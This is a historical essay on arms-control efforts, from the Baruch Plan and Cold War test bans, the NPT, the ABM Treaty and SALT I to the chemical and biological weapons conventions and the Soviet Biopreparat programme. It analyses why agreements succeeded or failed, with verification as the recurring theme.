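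The best evidence of Soviet intentions is the cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, which the historian David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned Moscow that its position looked weak because it seemed to reject any verification. On 7 November Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for leaving out international control, and suggested adding "special inspection bodies" under the Security Council. Stalin agreed two days later. The offer was mainly a response to criticism, and the Soviet bomb programme continued.

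Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. The first remark suggests Deadlock, in which Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did and no offer could have worked. The second suggests something closer to a stag hunt, in which he wanted one because the Americans would keep theirs, and convincing American restraint might have changed his mind. A crash programme fits either account. Deadlock is more likely, because Stalin thought he could catch up and does not seem to have feared an arms race. But the cables come from late 1946 and mostly concern tactics, so they can't show how he would have answered a better offer.

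American reluctance is easier to document because officials stated their conditions openly. The army was shrinking fast, and officials saw the bomb as protection for Europe against much larger Soviet forces. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both enough high-grade uranium and the skill to use poorer ore. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. The consultants, by contrast, believed in their plan and thought the monopoly would disappear anyway. The United States offered to give up its lead only in return for working controls, not a promise.

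This made the order of steps an obstacle. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, told Truman in July 1946 that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Under the plan, it would reveal both at the start, and the United States would then decide whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* complained similarly, asking why the Americans could go on making bombs during most of the transition. Baruch's December text did not help, since it let the Commission, where the Soviet Union was heavily outnumbered, judge when each stage was over.

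Gromyko's proposed sequence had the opposite fault. The United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months and then had no reliable way to find out whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Under either proposal, one side had to make itself vulnerable before it knew whether the other would do its part.

There is also good evidence that the Soviet Union feared inspection. Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet territory. Inspectors' maps of Soviet mines and laboratories would also have served as a list of targets, and several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. This is a severe form of the transparency–security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

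The consultants had tried to reduce the need for inspectors, but their plan would have brought foreign geologists, mine managers and plant engineers into each host country. They saw an advantage in these employees learning about the country's activities through their work. Stalin would have seen this as espionage. Skobel'tsyn expected any such authority to be American in practice. The inspection bodies that Stalin approved in November would have been under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

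The wider breakdown in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union made agreement harder. By the time Baruch spoke, the two governments had already quarrelled over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. The exposure of a Soviet spy ring early in 1946 had also made Americans more anxious about atomic secrets. Some accounts include later events as well. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, places the talks in the context of the Truman Doctrine of 1947 and the Berlin blockade of 1948, which help explain why the talks never recovered but came too late to explain the impasse of 1946.

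The veto probably mattered least, although it took up much of the public argument. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought Baruch was wrong to insist on removing it. If a great power broke the treaty by building bombs, the only serious punishment would be war, and other countries could go to war without the Security Council's permission. Baruch made so much of the issue in public that he left himself little room to compromise.

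### Could a different offer have succeeded?

Going back to the consultants' version would probably not have produced an agreement, at least in 1946. It would have removed the dispute over the veto, but the plan would still have begun with a survey of Soviet uranium, put foreign staff on Soviet territory and allowed the Americans to keep making bombs for an unstated period.

A more promising offer would have been for the United States to stop making bombs on the day the treaty took effect. The consultants' plan allowed for this, and the United States would have given up little. It had fewer than 20 bombs even in 1947, and it would have kept its plants and trained staff while the Authority got started. Baruch never made the offer, so nobody knows how Stalin would have replied. He would still have had to halt his own programme and admit the surveyors while the Americans kept their existing bombs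 and the knowledge to make more.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the outcome might have been different if Stalin had died in 1945, if the Soviet Union had been willing to accept junior status, if there had been less conflict over Europe and Asia, or if leaders had been far more worried about an arms race. These changes go well beyond rewording the offer. Zaidi and Dafoe also suggest that equal military strength would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. When the United States and the Soviet Union did agree to limit nuclear weapons, in later decades, both had large arsenals and neither had to give up the bomb.

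## Nuclear tests and missiles: US–Soviet agreements, 1958 to 1972

By 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs. Over the next 14 years they tried to limit nuclear tests, the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, missile defences and long-range missiles. They reached far more agreements than in the 1940s, but most of these did not cover the weapons they were working hardest to improve.

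### The testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Weapon designers could not rely on a new type of warhead until they had exploded one, so a halt to testing would slow the arms race without anyone having to count bombs. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. It had just finished a series of tests, and the Americans were about to start one.

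The timing infuriated President Dwight Eisenhower. He went ahead with the American series and told officials to add tests in case a pause followed. In August he announced that the United States would stop on 31 October. Both countries then hurried to test as much as they could. The Soviet Union exploded 17 devices in September and October and two more on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower chose to overlook the November tests.

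American officials disagreed about which side a pause in testing would favour. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), a study for the American research organisation CNA, traces their argument through government records. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, accepted that the Soviet Union would narrow the American lead if both countries kept testing, but he opposed a pause on its own because it would force the United States to drop some research. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, thought a pause would help the United States because it was ahead.

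Most American scientists then believed that seismographs could detect underground explosions with few or no visits to the other side's territory. The last American tests before the pause, some of which were meant to show whether seismographs could tell a bomb from a small earthquake, undermined that belief. In January 1959 Killian reported that the smallest explosion a network could reliably detect was about 20 kilotons (20,000 tons of TNT) rather than five. A country could therefore perhaps test a bomb as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima without other countries being sure of it.

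The United States now wanted monitoring posts inside the Soviet Union and inspections of suspicious sites. Douglas Dillon, a senior State Department official, said in February 1959 that his colleagues might not have opened talks if they had known these results the previous summer. He no longer expected an acceptable treaty, and wanted to make sure the United States did not get blamed. Eisenhower later proposed that scientists from both countries settle the technical facts together. The Soviet scientists had instructions to dispute any evidence that intrusive inspection was needed, and the meetings achieved nothing.

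The pause continued anyway. When its agreed term expired at the end of 1959, Eisenhower said the United States was free to test but would not do so for the time being. He had also secretly approved some experiments with nuclear yields equivalent to less than a pound of TNT, which McDonnell thinks broke at least the spirit of the moratorium.

In April 1961 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union had probably not tested in secret, because exposure would have done it too much political damage. This judgment did not reassure President John F. Kennedy's advisers for long. In May Robert Komer, a White House aide, wrote that the main military reason to resume testing was the growing risk that the Soviet Union would test secretly while the United States did not, rather than how much the United States would learn. His fear that the United States would be the only side to hold back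 fits a stag hunt.

When the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, met Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961, he renewed his threats to cut off Western access to Berlin and insisted on no more than three inspections a year. Kennedy came home looking for a way to leave the talks and have the Soviet side take the blame. On 30 August the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and two days later it exploded the first device. The United States followed on 15 September with a hurried series of tests that produced little useful data.

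The moratorium had lasted two years and ten months. It covered tests of every kind, making it the most ambitious limit on testing that the two countries kept during the Cold War. But it did not stop either side from preparing for the next series of tests, and the Soviet Union had prepared thoroughly. By the end of 1961, the Soviet Union had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest man-made explosion in history.

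### The Partial Test Ban of 1963

The two governments went back to arguing about inspections. Seismographs record an underground explosion as a tremor, and if the cause of a tremor is unclear, inspectors have to visit the site. The Americans wanted enough visits to deter cheating and to persuade a sceptical Senate to approve a treaty. Khrushchev regarded the visits as a cover for spying. In April 1959 he had accepted the idea of a yearly quota, but he never offered more than three visits. The Americans had once asked for 20 and had come down to seven by early 1963.

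Neither three nor seven inspections a year would have done much to raise the chance of catching a single secret test. Suppose, for illustration, that instruments left 100 unexplained tremors a year and one was a bomb. Inspectors choosing sites at random would find it 7% of the time with seven visits and 3% of the time with three. If ten of the tremors were bombs, the chance of finding at least one would be about 53% with seven visits and 27% with three. Good instruments would improve these odds by showing inspectors which tremors looked most suspicious. The numbers mattered more in politics, because many senators saw three visits as a token, while Khrushchev considered seven a concession to spies.

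Kennedy and Khrushchev avoided the problem of inspections by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Eisenhower had suggested a ban on atmospheric tests alone in April 1959, but Khrushchev had called it "deceptive to the world". After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both leaders were keener to reach an agreement. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators in Moscow took less than two weeks to write a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Countries can detect fallout or other signals from such tests at a distance, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

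The nuclear powers Hall (2026), in *30 years later*, notes, went on testing underground so that they could develop new weapons. Standard tallies, which differ by a few tests, give these approximate figures for the two main rivals:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly average, 1951–58 | 24 | 10 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
| Yearly average, 1964–71 | 42 | 17 |

The counts fell sharply after 1962, but that year was exceptional because both countries were making up for the moratorium. They tested more often in the eight years after the treaty than in the eight years before the moratorium. The treaty did end the fallout from their tests and ruled out the largest explosions, which nobody could safely contain underground. France and China did not sign it and continued to test in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

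### The bargain over nuclear sharing and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The two rivals kept improving their own nuclear weapons, but found it easier to agree that other countries should not have any. The Soviet Union feared a West German bomb above all, and the United States feared a Chinese one. China's first test, in October 1964, convinced both that one new nuclear power could lead to several more.

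The main obstacle to a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons was NATO's nuclear arrangements. The United States kept nuclear weapons in allied countries, under American control, for allied forces to use in a war. It was also considering the Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, including West Germany. American supporters of the fleet hoped it would make West Germany less likely to want its own bomb. Soviet leaders thought it would bring West Germany closer to having its own bomb and said it was incompatible with any such treaty.

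McDonnell identifies the bargain that made agreement possible. In October 1965 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, criticized the planned fleet but spoke of preventing the "further spread" of nuclear weapons, a phrase that did not rule out those already in Europe. Meanwhile, Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, set up a group in which NATO ministers could discuss nuclear planning. This gave West Germany a say in planning without giving it any weapons. The Soviet government first objected to the group and then tolerated it, and by September 1966 the fleet had lost its last important supporters in Washington.

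In October Gromyko, by then the Soviet foreign minister, told the Americans he needed a ban on nuclear states transferring warheads to non-nuclear states or to any alliance that included them. The two governments agreed on the wording of the treaty's first article in November 1966, and it hardly changed before the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. The wording did not mention the American weapons in Europe, so each side could accept it without settling the argument about them.

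Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States gave up a fleet it no longer wanted, and the Soviet Union accepted arrangements that already existed. Countries without the bomb gave up much more, in return for help with civilian nuclear technology and the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate towards disarmament. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the treaty was deep for these countries and shallow for the two rivals who wrote it. It now has more than 190 members and has probably kept the number of nuclear powers well below what officials feared in the 1960s, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left.

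McDonnell uses the nuclear-sharing bargain, the moratorium and an earlier American proposal for mutual overflights to identify three conditions for cooperation between great powers on nuclear risks. Neither side expects to gain on the other, officials are thinking years or decades ahead, and cheating is hard to hide. The nuclear-sharing bargain met all three. When the moratorium began, officials hoped for a permanent ban and were confident they could detect cheating. It collapsed after they had stopped expecting a ban and were no longer confident of detecting violations.

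These conditions are plausible, but three cases cannot show which matters most. The moratorium also fits the first condition badly. McDonnell concludes that the United States, as the leader in weapons technology, stood to gain more from a pause, yet the Soviet Union proposed it. McDonnell picked the cases to include both successes and failures, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such attempts succeed.

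### The limits of 1972

By the end of the 1960s the United States had stopped adding long-range missiles, while the Soviet Union was building them quickly. Both were also working on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which fire interceptors at incoming warheads. Many strategists thought these defences would make the race worse, because the obvious response was to build more missiles. A country with good defences might also be tempted to strike first and rely on them to stop whatever missiles its enemy had left. *The Purposes of Arms Control* points out that, by this logic, missile defences counted as offensive weapons.

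The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The ABM Treaty, which had no end date, allowed each country two defended sites with 100 launchers each, one near its capital and the other at a missile field. According to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, it also banned systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, and a 1974 amendment cut the limit to one site. The second agreement, called the Interim Agreement or SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers for five years.

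| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine missile launchers, if older launchers were retired | 710 | 950 |
| ABM launchers | 200, then 100 | 200, then 100 |

Published figures vary a little. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) gives 1,607 Soviet land-based missiles. An official history from the U.S. Department of Defense gives 744 American submarine missiles, but the agreement set the maximum at 710.

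The Soviet Union got the higher ceilings because the United States had more warheads and more accurate missiles, and the agreement limited neither warhead numbers nor accuracy. The freeze also required the United States to give up very little. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, states that the country had "no ongoing program but MIRV", meaning missiles with several separately aimed warheads. The United States did not intend to build more land-based missiles, and its next submarine missile was years away. The Soviet Union could finish the land-based launchers it was already building but could not start more.

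### What satellites changed

Checking the 1972 limits would have been much harder in the 1950s. At a 1955 summit, Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would let the other photograph it from the air. Khrushchev rejected the idea the same evening. The plan would have helped the United States more, because the locations of American bases were well known and those of Soviet bases were not. McDonnell notes that the photographs would also have helped the Americans choose targets.

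Satellites let each side monitor the other's weapons without needing permission to send inspectors. The United States recovered its first photographs from a spy satellite in August 1960, and the Soviet Union had its own within two years. Missile silos took a long time to dig, submarines spent months in recognisable shipyards, and ABM systems needed enormous radars, so each side could count them from orbit. An agreement that relied on these photographs exposed few new secrets because each side was already photographing the other, though the trade-off between transparency and security remained.

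Both 1972 agreements named "national technical means" as the way to check compliance, meaning satellites and a country's other remote sensors. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide weapons from them. Both had already spied on each other this way, and with this promise each formally accepted the practice.

Satellites could photograph a missile silo, but the photographs did not show how many warheads the missile carried. Time magazine reported this problem before the talks began. With the equipment available, each side could verify a limit on launchers but not one on warheads.

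### How multiple warheads escaped

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, releases several warheads that can each hit a different target. The United States began testing MIRVs in 1968. They were a cheap way to add warheads without building more missiles, and they could overwhelm a Soviet ABM system by sending more warheads than it could intercept.

They also made it more attractive to strike first. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos and needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all 100 will destroy 50 enemy missiles and have none left. If each carries ten, an attacker can destroy all 100 enemy missiles with 20 of its own and have 80 left. In a crisis, each side would have a strong reason to fire before it lost its missiles.

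Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, wanted to ban MIRVs. In 1969 he warned that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". The Pentagon wanted to carry on with them. In 1970 the two governments made proposals that each had good reason to expect the other to refuse:

| | Flight tests | Production | Deployment | On-site inspection |
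|---|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| Soviet proposal | Allowed | Banned | Banned | Refused |

The American proposal concentrated on missile tests, which other countries could monitor with radars and listening posts that followed a missile as it released its warheads. The Soviet proposal relied on a production ban, which was the hardest to check because nobody outside a factory could tell what it was making. It also ruled out the inspections that might have verified the ban.

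The proposals also reflected the American lead. The United States had already tested MIRVs successfully, and the Soviet Union had not begun testing them. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union could never test one, while American factories could legally build thousands and store them for use after the treaty ended. Under the Soviet plan, the Soviet Union could catch up through testing, and the Americans would have to trust that Soviet factories were not making MIRVs.

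A member of the American delegation told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that the delegation had tried to remove the loophole by asking Washington for permission to add a production ban to its offer and change nothing else. The White House refused. Senior Soviet officials later told the delegate that they thought their government would have agreed to a test ban, even though it would have preserved the American lead. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, believed that Soviet leaders were not ready for any ban.

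The delegate's evidence is second-hand, and Soviet officials had little to lose by claiming that they would have accepted an offer nobody made. The 1972 briefing notes blame the Soviet counterproposal and do not mention that the American plan let the United States continue production. Nixon and Kissinger clearly did not want a ban. Kieninger shows that they hoped MIRVs would restore some of the superiority that the United States had lost as the Soviet Union built more missiles. They rejected a ban on testing and deployment before the Soviet Union formally proposed, in December 1970, to settle missile defences first and leave offensive weapons for later. University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* describes this sequence.

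Negotiators also had little time, because the United States put its first land-based MIRVs into service in June 1970, soon after the talks on them had begun. Many people concluded that a ban had become impossible to verify, since inspectors would now have to look inside the nose of each missile. Potter (1977) called this a myth and argued that an effective ban was still possible. Even so, deployment made verification harder, because observers now had to establish which missiles carried the new warheads instead of only having to notice a test.

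In June 1972 Kissinger told senators he was confident the United States would keep its lead in warheads while SALT I lasted, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs too. By the administration's count, the American missiles that SALT I allowed carried about 5,900 warheads and the Soviet ones about 3,700. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Its larger missiles could eventually carry more warheads each than the American ones, so the American advantage was temporary. By 1990 each country counted more than 10,000 strategic warheads.

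The ABM Treaty removed one of the original reasons for MIRVs by ruling out a large Soviet missile defense for them to overwhelm. By then the United States had begun to deploy them, and neither country took them off its missiles. In 1993 the American and Russian presidents signed START II, which would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, but the treaty never took effect.

### How long the limits lasted

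The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. Both sides had kept to the treaty's limit on launchers. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal because he wanted to build defences against missiles from smaller countries, and the treaty ended in June 2002.

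SALT I formally expired in October 1977, but both governments said they would continue to respect it while they negotiated a replacement. They signed SALT II in 1979. The United States never ratified it, but both sides broadly observed the launcher limits until President Ronald Reagan abandoned them in 1986. START I, signed in 1991, added on-site inspections. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

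Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. It refused inspections and stopped sending data, but promised to stay within the treaty's main limits, according to the nuclear-security organisation NTI. President Vladimir Putin later offered to keep those limits informally for a year after the treaty ended. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that New START expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply. Six days later the Russian foreign minister said Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did. An American official had already said the United States could deploy more of its stored weapons if the president ordered it.

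*After New START* (2026) says that US and Russian strategic forces are now without binding limits for the first time since the early 1970s. That overlooks the years after 1977, when the United States and the Soviet Union mostly relied on unratified promises to limit their missiles. The present arrangement is weaker, because the United States has not publicly made such a promise.

The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In their joint declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), they promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but set no limits. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) found no timetable for the dialogue and no plan for arms-control talks. Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) reported that Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the day after the summit that there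 were no grounds to expect formal talks with the United States, with or without China.

The Partial Test Ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty are still in force. A treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but has not taken effect, because several countries with nuclear weapons have not ratified it. Even so, neither the United States nor Russia has announced a nuclear test since the early 1990s. According to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026), both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. President Donald Trump also accused Russia and China of already testing, which they denied.

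### How the attempts turned out

The two 1972 agreements limited different technologies, so they count separately. The failed talks on MIRVs form another episode.

| Attempt | Did the rivals agree? | Did the limits cover the leading edge? | Did they last ten years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing moratorium, 1958 | Yes, without a treaty | Yes | No, less than three years |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Yes | No, underground tests continued | Yes, still in force |
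| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Yes | No, it mainly limited other countries | Yes, still in force |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Yes, 30 years |
| SALT I, 1972: missile launchers | Yes | Partly, it capped launchers but not MIRVs | Yes, about 14 years, mostly by informal observance |
| MIRVs, 1970–72 | No | No | No |

Only the ABM Treaty gets a clear yes to all three questions, and critics can object that neither country wanted large missile defences anyway. Many American scientists doubted that the interceptors would work. The Senate had preserved the American programme by a single vote in 1969, and the United States closed its only site in 1976, soon after finishing it. If the Soviet government had similar doubts, the treaty confirmed a choice that both countries would have made without it.

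But neither side could be sure of that in 1972, and each had reason to build more missiles if it expected the other to build missile defences. The treaty also restricted the United States after its interest in missile defence revived. Reagan announced a large research programme on space-based defences in 1983, and Congress insisted that the programme's tests stay within the treaty's traditional interpretation.

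## Poison gas and germ weapons: bans signed, broken and kept

Governments have made four main agreements against poison gas and germ weapons. The Hague declaration of 1899 and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only their use in war, so a country could still develop them and keep them ready. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned the weapons themselves.

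| | Use in war | Development and stockpiling | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration, 1899 | Gas projectiles banned | Allowed | None |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Banned between parties, but many kept a right to retaliate | Allowed | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Banned | Banned | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Banned | Banned | Yes |

A ban on using gas or germ weapons is easier to check than a ban on making or storing them. Troops under a gas attack usually know it at once. A laboratory or a stockpile is much easier to hide, because the equipment that makes the weapons can also make vaccines, dyes or pesticides.

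### The Hague declaration and the attack at Ypres

In 1899, before any army had a gas shell in service, delegates to the first Hague Conference agreed to give up projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread suffocating or harmful gases. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* (1899) applied only in wars between its parties, and it lapsed if a country outside the agreement joined the fighting. Britain did not join until August 1907, according to a treaty paper from its foreign ministry (FCDO, 1907). The United States never joined; its naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, did not want to rule out a weapon that nobody had yet developed, and doubted that choking men was any crueller than drowning them by torpedoing their ship.

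On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened about 5,700 cylinders and let the wind carry 150 tons of chlorine into the French and British trenches. The gas quickly killed about 1,000 soldiers and injured another 4,000, according to *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017).

In the same book, the legal historian Miloš Vec collects the arguments that German officials and lawyers made, mostly after the war, to defend the attack. The simplest was that the declaration covered only projectiles, and a cylinder is not a projectile. When a member of the British Parliament raised this point in May 1915, Harold Tennant, a junior war minister, conceded that the wording covered only projectiles but replied that "obviously the diffusion of the gases was the object of the prohibition" (Hansard, the parliamentary record, 1915).

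Germany later fired gas shells as well, and its lawyers argued that some of these shells also scattered metal fragments, so spreading gas was not their "sole" object. Other defenders argued that the real purpose of a gas shell was to put enemy soldiers out of action, an argument that would excuse any gas shell. A separate Hague rule banned "poison or poisoned arms", but before 1914 most lawyers had discussed it in connection with things like contaminated wells, and German writers denied that gas was a poison in this sense.

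Germany also claimed that France had used gas first. In June 1915 an official *German Statement on the Use of Poison Gas* reprinted French instructions, dated two months before Ypres, for grenades and rifle cartridges that irritated the eyes, nose and throat. The claim was partly true, since France had used a non-lethal irritant in August 1914. But according to the French instructions the vapour was not deadly, at least in small quantities, while the German chlorine killed hundreds of men. Vec notes that modern scholars reject the idea that Germany was only responding to France. The claim also undermines the argument about cylinders. A reprisal is an otherwise illegal act in response to someone else's illegal act, so a government that defends its conduct as a reprisal admits that the rule applied. Britain and France later defended their own use of gas in the same way.

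Some German officers did not think they needed a loophole. In a 1902 handbook, the German General Staff stated that a country at war could use any means necessary to achieve its aims, limited by custom but not by international law.

By the last years of the war, both sides used gas daily, and the main belligerents suffered nearly 1.3 million gas casualties. In February 1918 the International Committee of the Red Cross asked them all to stop using it, but the appeal failed.

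The declaration was easy to accept in 1899, when nobody had anything to give up. By 1915 Germany had an army stuck in trenches, a shortage of explosives and a very strong chemical industry, so it wanted gas far more than it had in 1899.

### What the Geneva Protocol left open

After the war, diplomats failed to find a way to limit the production of poison gas. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee concluded that nobody could supervise research, and that industry used too many of the war gases for governments to restrict their manufacture. The American delegation insisted on at least banning their use in war. The resulting treaty never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines.

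*The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) describes the next attempt, at a conference on the arms trade. The United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. Countries without a chemical industry pointed out that this would leave them with no gas while the producers kept theirs. The delegates agreed instead to ban the use of gas, in a treaty open to every country. Poland's General Kazimierz Sosnkowski persuaded them to add germ weapons, which he warned could be made "with absolute secrecy".

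The Protocol worked like a contract because its parties bound themselves only "as between themselves". They owed nothing to countries outside it, and if one party used gas, the countries it attacked could use gas in return. France, the Soviet Union and Britain stated these limits in formal reservations when they joined between 1926 and 1930, as the membership list attached to the Protocol's official text (1925) shows. Germany joined in 1929 without reservations. Japan had not joined by the Second World War, and the United States did not ratify until 1975.

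For most of the great powers, the Protocol amounted to a promise not to use gas first. They could still develop and stockpile it, and several did. Japan opened a factory for mustard gas and tear gas in 1928, the year the Protocol took effect.

### Ethiopia and China

Ethiopia joined the Protocol on 18 September 1935. Italy, also a party, invaded the next month and in December began using gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians who had no protection against it. Red Cross doctors documented the injuries, and Emperor Haile Selassie protested to the League of Nations. The League did not impose effective sanctions, and Italy won the war in May 1936.

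China complained to the League in October 1937 that Japanese troops were using mustard gas, and returned in 1938 with evidence of more attacks. League members did little except repeat that the civilised world had condemned such weapons. China later accused Japan of spreading plague in several cities, killing hundreds. In 1942 British and American experts dismissed the report as not credible.

Jeanne Guillemin, who tells this history in the volume by Friedrich and colleagues, considers the Chinese accusations well supported. In *Holding Their Breath* (EuropeNow, 2024), a review of a book by Marion Girard Dorsey, the historian Richard Overy agrees that Japan sometimes used gas but accepts Dorsey's view that the Allies lacked firm proof at the time. The Allies also had a reason to be cautious about accepting the Chinese evidence, because they would then have had to decide whether to carry out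 their threat to answer gas with gas. After the war, American military intelligence officers helped get the charges dropped from the Tokyo war crimes trial.

### Why armies in Europe held back, 1939 to 1945

Most governments expected gas to be used in the next European war. Britain and Germany both prepared for it, but neither used it on the battlefield. Historians usually explain this by fear of retaliation, limited military value or revulsion, and the evidence is stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

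Revulsion is the weakest explanation for why Germany did not use gas in battle, since its government murdered millions of people, many of them in gas chambers. It had some influence on the Allies. President Franklin Roosevelt respected the Protocol although the United States had not ratified it, and Overy finds a general abhorrence of gas among Allied officials. But Churchill considered using gas against a German landing in 1940, and British and American planners discussed using it again for the invasion of France in 1944 and the planned invasion of Japan in 1945. Both governments also burned cities, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs.

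Military value explains more of the restraint in World War II. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, points out that Germany could not yet deliver many of its newest agents when the war began. It then won quickly without them, and later ran short of raw materials. Gas suits a stalemate better than a fast advance, because attackers have to cross the ground they have contaminated.

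Fear of retaliation best explains where armies used gas. Italy used it against Ethiopia and Japan used it against China, neither of which could reply in kind. Neither Italy nor Japan used gas on any scale against Britain or the United States, which could. In 1943 and 1944 the Royal Air Force built up its stock of gas bombs and listed German cities to attack if Germany used gas first. The Allies also worried about starting a gas war by accident. When a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari in December 1943 released mustard gas from an Allied ship, the Allies tried hard to conceal the release.

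Fear alone can't explain the restraint on gas, though. Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities even though each could retaliate. Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* compares three kinds of attack that governments wanted to avoid when the war started. Submarines were soon sinking merchant ships outside the agreed limits. Restraint in bombing lasted about a year, while restraint on gas lasted throughout the war.

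One likely reason is that gas offered less military advantage than submarines or bombers. Submarines could cut off Britain's food and bombers could reach factories that armies could not, whereas an army that started a gas war would probably gain a few days' surprise and then have to fight in masks. The rule on gas was also clearer. A bomber crew aiming at a railway yard might hit the houses beside it, and the two sides could then disagree about who had broken the rules, but nobody could release chlorine by a similar mistake. The Protocol probably helped by making any use of gas an obvious breach, but the gas that each side kept in reserve did more to deter the other from using it.

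### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

Germ weapons attracted less military interest than gas. Experts who advised the League of Nations in 1924 saw little use for a weapon that spread unpredictably, crossed borders and might go on killing after the war. The United States nevertheless built a biological arsenal after 1945. In November 1969 President Nixon gave it up without asking for anything in return. American nuclear weapons already deterred attacks, and some of his advisers feared that research on germ weapons would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

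The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its parties promised "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons, so they could not keep a supply for retaliation. Governments that suspected cheating could consult each other or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The treaty created no inspectorate. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, a comparison of five security agreements, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) blame the later violations on this lack of inspectors.

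The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons for decades and expanded the work after signing. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a network of research and production sites that looked like a civilian organisation. Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people and ran until 1991. Its staff produced large quantities of anthrax bacteria and smallpox virus and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile.

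Outsiders had one serious warning, in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, while the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The argument went on for years because nobody could send inspectors to settle it.

Western governments learned the scale of the programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, 16 years after Biopreparat began. Ken Alibek, a senior manager at Biopreparat, went to the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

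Alibek later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and that he changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991. He had a motive to say this, having spent his career making anthrax. But if many Soviet officials did believe the Americans were cheating, the lack of inspections did harm in two ways. It hid the Soviet programme from the Americans, and it left the Soviet Union without proof that the American programme had ended.

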